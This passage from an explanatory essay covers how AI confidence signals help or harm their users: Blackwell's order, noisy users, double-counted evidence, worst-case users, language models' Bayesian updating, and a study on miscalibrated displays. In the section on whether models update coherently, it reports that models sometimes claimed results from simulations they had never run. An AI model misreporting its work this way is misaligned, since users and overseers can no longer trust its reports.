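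All these answers are worth accepting, so the signal gives this user nothing useful to act on, and the user loses only by rejecting some answers by mistake. Without the signal, the user loses an average of 0.142 per answer. The signal makes the choice harder for the half of the answers in the 55% group, where accepting looks only slightly better than rejecting. With the signal, the average loss is 0.269 in that group and 0.033 in the 75% group, or 0.151 overall.

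In a choice between two options, however, mistakes lower a logit user's expected payoff by at most 0.28 times the noise parameter. A more informative signal therefore can't lower the expected payoff by more than that, whereas the loss from overreaction has no upper limit.

The order survives completely if the apparent noise reflects real changes in what the user wants, as in McFadden's derivation of the logit formula. An editor might reject a good answer because a colleague happens to be free to look it up. If we count these changing circumstances as part of the payoff, its expected value is, up to a constant,

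ln(1 + e^d)

The function is 3.049 at d = 3, and its values at d = 1 and d = 5 average 3.160, so the signal now helps. It is convex because it averages over many users, each of whom makes the best choice for their circumstances. The same record of choices fits both interpretations, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell whether better information would help.

Noise in decisions can hurt the person making them but help someone who observes several people's decisions. In the stock-market example from Huang and colleagues, an expert who always follows the evidence earns 0.50 on average, and a noisy one earns 0.43. Someone who sees the decisions of several noisy experts, and knows how they respond to evidence, can earn 0.51, compared with 0.50 if the experts are perfectly rational.

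### Counting the same evidence twice

A user with two signals can read each one correctly and still combine them badly. One common mistake is to treat two sources as independent when they share evidence, which economists call correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when an AI's advice harms a person who doesn't use it as a Bayesian would. In the model, the person estimates an unknown number from their own evidence and an AI's estimate, and the loss is the squared error. The person's gain from the advice equals what a Bayesian would gain from it, minus a penalty for misusing it.

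Each source has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose the prior and the person's own evidence each have a precision of 1. Without the AI, the expected squared error is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. Now add an AI with a precision of 0.5 that draws three quarters of its evidence from what the person already knows. A Bayesian would allow for the overlap and reduce the error to 0.489. For a person who ignores it, the error is

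1/T + 2λa/T²

where a is the AI's precision, λ is the overlap and T is the sum of the three precisions. This comes to 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52, so the person would have been more accurate without the AI.

If the overlap is less than half, the advice always helps. If the overlap is three quarters, the advice helps only when the AI's precision exceeds 1, and then the AI alone is more accurate than the person with the AI. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI systems improve, as long as the systems draw on the same pool of evidence.

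Confidence signals from a single model seem likely to overlap, because they all come from the same hidden states. Suppose that in the thousand-answer example every unanimous answer also has a high token score. A user who treats the signals as independent then gives unanimous answers a 0.971 chance of being right, when the correct figure is 0.909. If this user's threshold is 0.95, accepting a right answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 19. The user correctly rejects everything with either signal alone, but with both accepts 200 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a total of 200 − 19 × 20 = −180.

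### When users don't maximise expected utility

Blackwell's guarantee also depends on the user maximising expected utility. Economists have studied people who instead prepare for the worst case when they don't know the probabilities. Such people can be better off without free information, even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly to every theory they consider possible.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a user gains 20 from accepting a right answer and loses 10 from accepting a wrong one. Accepting an answer is then worth 5 on average. A second model marks each answer "yes" or "no". The user knows that the marks separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but doesn't know whether "yes" means right or wrong. Whichever mark an answer gets, it could therefore be wrong, and accepting it could lose 10. A user who judges by the worst case rejects the answer and gets 0 instead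 of 5.

Before seeing the mark, this user would have committed to ignoring it if they could. Whitmeyer cites several papers in which information harms people with similar preferences, and also cites Li and Zhou (2016), who showed that the Blackwell order holds for almost all uncertainty-averse users who can commit to a plan before seeing the signal.

### Whether language models update coherently

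The user of a confidence signal is increasingly a language model. It may decline to answer when its own confidence is low, or accept or reject another model's output. In these cases, whether Blackwell's order applies depends partly on how well the model updates on the signal.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, by adding different kinds of evidence to questions. It measured the changes in all three confidence signals (token probability, agreement among samples and stated confidence). All three rose when the evidence was true and relevant. But on maths word problems, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

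A model can update its confidence poorly and still give a good signal. Under Bayes' rule, irrelevant evidence should not change confidence, but GPT-3.5's confidence on science questions fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when the prompt included evidence for a different question. Its accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so the drop in confidence was a useful warning to anyone relying on its answers.

More recent models do much better when they can reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of proteins and told models the exact probabilities linking each class to laboratory test results. The models chose tests, saw the results and updated their probabilities over eight classes. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. The newer ones often identified the most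 likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, which is the kind of error Whitmeyer's theorem concerns.

With reasoning on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posteriors, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's performance. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly without tools. Filbry and colleagues found that models identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

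These models received the exact probabilities they needed. A model that acts on a confidence signal usually has a harder task, because it has to estimate from graded answers how often answers at each signal value are correct.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for sets of bets that would guarantee a profit against a model's stated probabilities, as Andrews and Sarkar did. They usually found such bets in more than half of cases when they asked related questions in separate chats. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. Software that requests each confidence score in a separate call may therefore get inconsistent numbers from a model that could have given consistent ones.

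Other tests point to problems that reasoning may not solve. A Bayesian's expected belief after the next piece of evidence always equals the current belief, because anyone who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models broke this rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the correlation between models' belief updates and those required by Bayes' rule weakened as games went on. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models still deviated from Bayes' rule after the researchers told them to follow it.

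A model can also hold better beliefs than it acts on. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights to a traveller and learn the traveller's preferences over five rounds. It compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant's recommendations and the other trained on the traveller's true choices. The first made the Bayesian recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%.

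Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes to read each model's beliefs about the traveller from its hidden states. The model trained on true choices had less accurate beliefs, and its recommendations did not use all the information in those beliefs. When they gave it the other model's beliefs, its recommendations improved but remained worse than the other model's. This model would therefore use only part of any better information about the traveller, much like a person who underreacts.

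### Learning from a miscalibrated display

For a Bayesian, a miscalibrated probability and its recalibrated version are the same signal. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* shows, with an experiment from November 2026, that they can affect people differently. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can be evidence of cancer. They practised on 100 images with the correct answers and on another 100 with the predictions of an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. Then they took a test without help.

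Each participant saw one of three displays. The first gave the classifier's original probabilities, which were underconfident. The second gave recalibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. The third gave only the predicted category. Apart from rounding to whole percentages, the two probability displays are equivalent in Blackwell's order, and the categories are a garbling of either.

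The cautious display reduced people's calibration error (the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.063 to 0.041. The error hardly changed in the other two groups. All the participants began by giving probabilities that were too extreme. According to the study's fitted averages, and ignoring a small overall bias, when people in the cautious group said 90% before seeing the display, the cell was a blast about 65% of the time. When they said 90% afterwards, it was a blast about 77% of the time.

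The participants seem to have learned to be less certain in general, but not to tell which cells called for less certainty. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in every group. After recalibration, the judgements from the final test were only slightly more informative than the early ones, by about the same amount in each group. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison and made it by inspecting the curves, without a statistical test.

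The experiment measured what people learned from the AI, not how well they made decisions while seeing its predictions. The paper cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's confidence was exaggerated, because they trusted it more. The display that works best for teaching may therefore be wrong for decision-making. The study also covers only one visual task and a single session with novices.

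### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration completely fixes the mistake made by the program at the start of this section. Replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0 lets the program accept only the right answers, and its average payoff rises from −5 to 10. More generally, a user who takes scores at face value acts like a Bayesian once the scores are calibrated, so Blackwell's order applies to that user again.

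Recalibration does not help users who misread calibrated numbers. The 9/16 and 5/8 in Whitmeyer's examples were already correct posteriors. A designer who knew a user's distortion could try to cancel it by changing the display. To make the underreacting user believe 5/8, the display would have to show 3/4. But even showing 100% would raise this user's belief only to 3/4, so with a threshold of 0.8 they would never accept anything. The changed numbers would also mislead anyone who read them correctly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* says that any such change should be disclosed and that the calibrated probability should remain available.

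Calibrating two signals separately doesn't prevent double-counting either. In the thousand-answer example, both signals were calibrated before the user multiplied them. Estimating one posterior for each combination of readings, and showing the user only that number, avoids the problem. Recalibration also can't make a noisy user's choices more consistent, but a program that knows the user's threshold can choose for them.

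Removing detail sometimes helps. The underreacting user earned more when the readings at 5/8 and 7/8 were merged. But the museum editor, with a threshold of 0.8 and a loss of 4 on each error, would gain 0.125 per answer from the three-reading signal and nothing from the merged one. A company should therefore measure what real users earn with each version of a display before choosing one. If the user is a program or a language model, the company can run it on graded answers and add up the payoffs from its actual choices.
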